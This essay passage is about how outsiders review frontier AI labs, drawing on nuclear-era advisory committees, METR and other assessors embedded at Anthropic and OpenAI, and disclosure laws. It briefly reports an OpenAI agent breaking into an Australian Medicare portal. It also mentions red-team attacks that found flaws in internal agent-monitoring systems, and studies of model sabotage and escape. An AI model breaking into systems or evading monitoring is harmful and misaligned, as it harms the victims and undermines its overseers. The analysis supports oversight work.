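Any arrangement for cleared reviewers has to settle who picks them, what they may see and whom they may tell. The Atomic Energy Commission's arrangement was good on paper. A 1946 law gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. The president appointed them, so the commission couldn't choose sympathetic reviewers. They could see nearly all of its weapons work, and they reported to the commissioners, not to the public.

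Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to start a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who met advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never build one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to ask other countries first for a joint promise not to build one.

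The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the idea but could not conclude that the country should hold back. Oppenheimer later left this letter out when he described the committee's views to Congress, which shows that a dissent can go unreported even when a group does the review.

Truman overruled the committee on January 31, 1950. His final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes, and he mainly wanted to know whether the Soviets could build the bomb too. The committee's technical advice had been fairly good. It had given the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. The 1949 design did turn out to be unworkable, but another design worked in November 1952.

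The public heard about all this by accident in November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson complained on television that scientists couldn't keep secrets. In doing so, he revealed that they were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who had written the official history of the atomic bomb project, was the only commissioner to vote against the decision. The Energy Department vacated it in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death. Any reviewer watching in 1954 could see that they might lose their access if they gave unwelcome advice to the people who controlled it.

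Still, the committee did better than Szilard's petition. Its members knew the secret, so they could argue about the actual bomb, and their objection reached someone with the power to decide. Reviewers have done their job if the decision-maker hears their objection before making the decision, even if they are overruled.

Letting reviewers choose their own colleagues also protects their independence, but they can still lose their funding. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the American government on secret technical questions, picks its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted JASON to admit three people DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its contract. The group survived because another Pentagon office took over its funding.

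### Two laboratories that checked each other

In 1952, the United States also opened a rival to Los Alamos at Livermore, California, against the General Advisory Committee's advice. Livermore's first bomb test was so weak that it left part of the tower standing.

Each laboratory had the skills and clearances to judge the other's work, and competition for money gave it a reason to examine that work closely. In the 1980s Livermore reported impressive results for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which the Reagan administration hoped would shoot down missiles. Scientists at the two laboratories realized that the instrument measuring the beam had been producing some of the signal itself. Livermore's own head of weapons design had already written a letter to correct what Edward Teller was telling the White House, but the laboratory's director wouldn't send it. The laser's supporters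 were clearly attached to the result, but the error was harder to protect because people outside Livermore could read the data.

The check became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. The laboratories could no longer settle a disagreement with a nuclear test, so each now studies the other's designs with its own computer programs. AI companies judging whether a model is safe are in a similar position, since they don't want to find out by letting it misbehave.

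Rivalry between labs is a limited check. Livermore might tell Washington that a Los Alamos bomb wouldn't work, but it had no reason to say that the country had enough bombs.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when they tested each other's released models and published the results. They would be much less willing to let a competitor test a secret model, because the tests would show how far ahead they were. They could more easily let in a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

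### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. It says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

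Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners are government employees, and a bank can't legally refuse them documents or ask them to leave. METR is there by invitation, but it publishes its findings, while examiners' reports normally stay secret. Even examiners with legal access don't always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its examiners had 31 open warnings against it and hadn't forced it to fix the problems.

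METR had been working with Anthropic's private data for two months when the company made its announcement. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

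Their most useful finding may have been a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best guess just below two, called that guess more likely too high than too low, and added that it was plausible the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence wasn't false, but outsiders could learn how close the company thought it was to a factor of 2 only because somebody independent had read both versions.

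This mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a certain amount of acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

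A few weeks earlier, Anthropic removed nothing from a METR review, although the terms at the time allowed it to veto the whole review. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. The later team had seen far more, so Anthropic had far more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of how open a company is, since the easiest way to keep it low is to show reviewers very little.

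In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, replied on December 4 that the redactions covered "highly commercially sensitive" information that could help other developers go faster. The company would not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

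Anthropic's reason may be good, since competitors would want a method that doubles the speed of research, but the company is the only judge of that. In an earlier case, METR (2026) checked the labels on five redactions in a report on whether a Claude model might sabotage the company's work. It found that one redaction labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. A company could let a regulator or a few cleared parliamentary staff do the same kind of check in a locked room, without giving anyone a copy.

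METR's word would be easier to rely on if METR were checking against an agreed standard. When an accountant says that a company's books follow the rules, readers know roughly what that means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. METR's own team wasn't unanimous about the speedup. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that more people can argue about it, which is close to Kokotajlo's view.

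### What six more people risk and what they find

At the Los Alamos rate, six reviewers would add less than one percentage point to a thirty-person group's risk of a leak over three years. Reviewers who visit several companies are also attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. It also disclosed that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It has its own compartments, with six levels of confidentiality, and says its staff discuss unreleased models only by code name (METR, 2026).

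The benefits are easier to see in narrower work. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found more vulnerabilities. METR lists both exercises among its publications. One or two people trying to break the monitoring were enough to find these flaws, as a single critic had been enough for Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI.

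### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave), and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

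The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's. The details come from the companies' pages and from the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | Access | What it may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Its findings, with no veto | Redactions in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Redactions, delays and any use of what staff say |
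| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Its findings | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | Results for released models only | Redactions, delays, extra access and the choice of staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | General lessons and findings | Redactions and delays |

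The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees could matter a great deal. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that interviews help reviewers find their blind spots and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

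OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some control over conversations is reasonable, because a remark over lunch may be wrong. But an employee worried about a secret project is unlikely to confide in a reviewer who has to tell the company first.

In the six-week Transluce pilot, Transluce staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it, even though outsiders know least about such models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that an unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. The board therefore gets more information than the public, much as the commissioners did from the General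 Advisory Committee.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, where people who find a flaw often give the maker about 90 days to fix it, then publish whether or not it is fixed. If the delay had no deadline, OpenAI could in effect block publication.

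Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what Apollo asked for and what it got.

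They know about the dispute only because Apollo insisted on the right to describe its limits in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". It reveals nothing that would help a rival train a model, so a company needs a strong reason to refuse it.

### What the law makes companies disclose

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them when they become awkward. The law requires less, but a company can't opt out of it.

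Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess the risks of internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

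The state therefore gets some information about internal deployment, but little of it reaches the public. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. The quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests. They also describe the company's own assessment, which no outsider has to check. An earlier draft of the law would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

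The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The largest companies must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who complained. These rules improve on the exit agreements of 2024.

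Under SB 53, an engineer from another team who discovers a hazard by chance, as Emilio Segrè did at Oak Ridge, may not count as a protected employee, though California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a crime or a broken regulation. The new rules don't cover contractors. They also appear not to cover the METR and Apollo staff working inside the companies, who have to rely on their contracts.

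In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must report to the EU's AI Office on each model before putting it on the market, and generally have to use independent evaluators. First incident reports are due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself.

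But the European rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market. The law's preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's own processes may be exempt, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the next model might qualify, though lawyers will probably dispute this for years.

Every deadline also starts when the company knows about an incident. Finding out can be expensive, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehaving agents may find something it has to report, but it would break no deadline if it never looked.

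### Three months to tell Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government learned of the breach in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

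Australia waited between nine and seventeen weeks, depending on the exact dates. Even nine weeks is four times California's 15 days and more than twelve times the European code's five days. OpenAI may not have broken either rule, though, because a break-in with minor effects could easily fall outside both. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The European definition also requires serious harm.

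If the breach had met those definitions, the reports would have gone to authorities in California and the EU. Neither law requires a company to tell a foreign government that its agent has entered that government's system. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to report on the organization holding the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

Judging OpenAI fairly also requires knowing when it found out about the breach. If its staff knew in June, they kept quiet for most of the summer. If they found out only in September, they told the government fairly quickly, but their monitoring had failed for months to detect that an agent had broken into a health system. These failures need different remedies, so a company should record when an incident happened, when somebody noticed it and when the company told the victim, and show all three dates to its reviewers.

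Secrecy is a poor excuse for either delay. To protect itself, Australia needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, and what it had accessed. OpenAI could have shared this without revealing anything about how it had trained the agent. A company could reasonably aim to send a victim those facts within a day or two of confirming them and explain later.

### Questions for an assessor

These questions work for a board member judging a company's plan, a regulator, or a reviewer deciding whether to accept an invitation.

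1. Who chose the reviewers, who pays them, and who can remove them? METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can afford to lose a company's goodwill. A small firm with one big client can't.
2. Do they have the skills to judge this particular system? Byrnes's critics had a point when they asked who was left.
3. Can they look at something nobody sent them to look at? If every request needs a reason, they will mostly find what the company already suspects.
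4. Can an employee talk to them without a manager finding out?
5. Does the review include models the company uses only internally, connected to everything they can reach at work?
6. Who decides what to redact, and does anyone outside the company read the full version? Someone should check each redaction against the reason given for it.
7. Can the reviewers say publicly what the company refused to show them?
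8. How long can the company delay publication, and what happens on the last day?
9. If the reviewers find that an agent has harmed someone, may they tell the victim or a regulator themselves?
10. Who has to answer their findings, by when, and can that person stop the project? The answer should be a name and a date. If the only person who can stop it is the one who started it, the review may still be worth having, but the assessor should say plainly that it is only advice.
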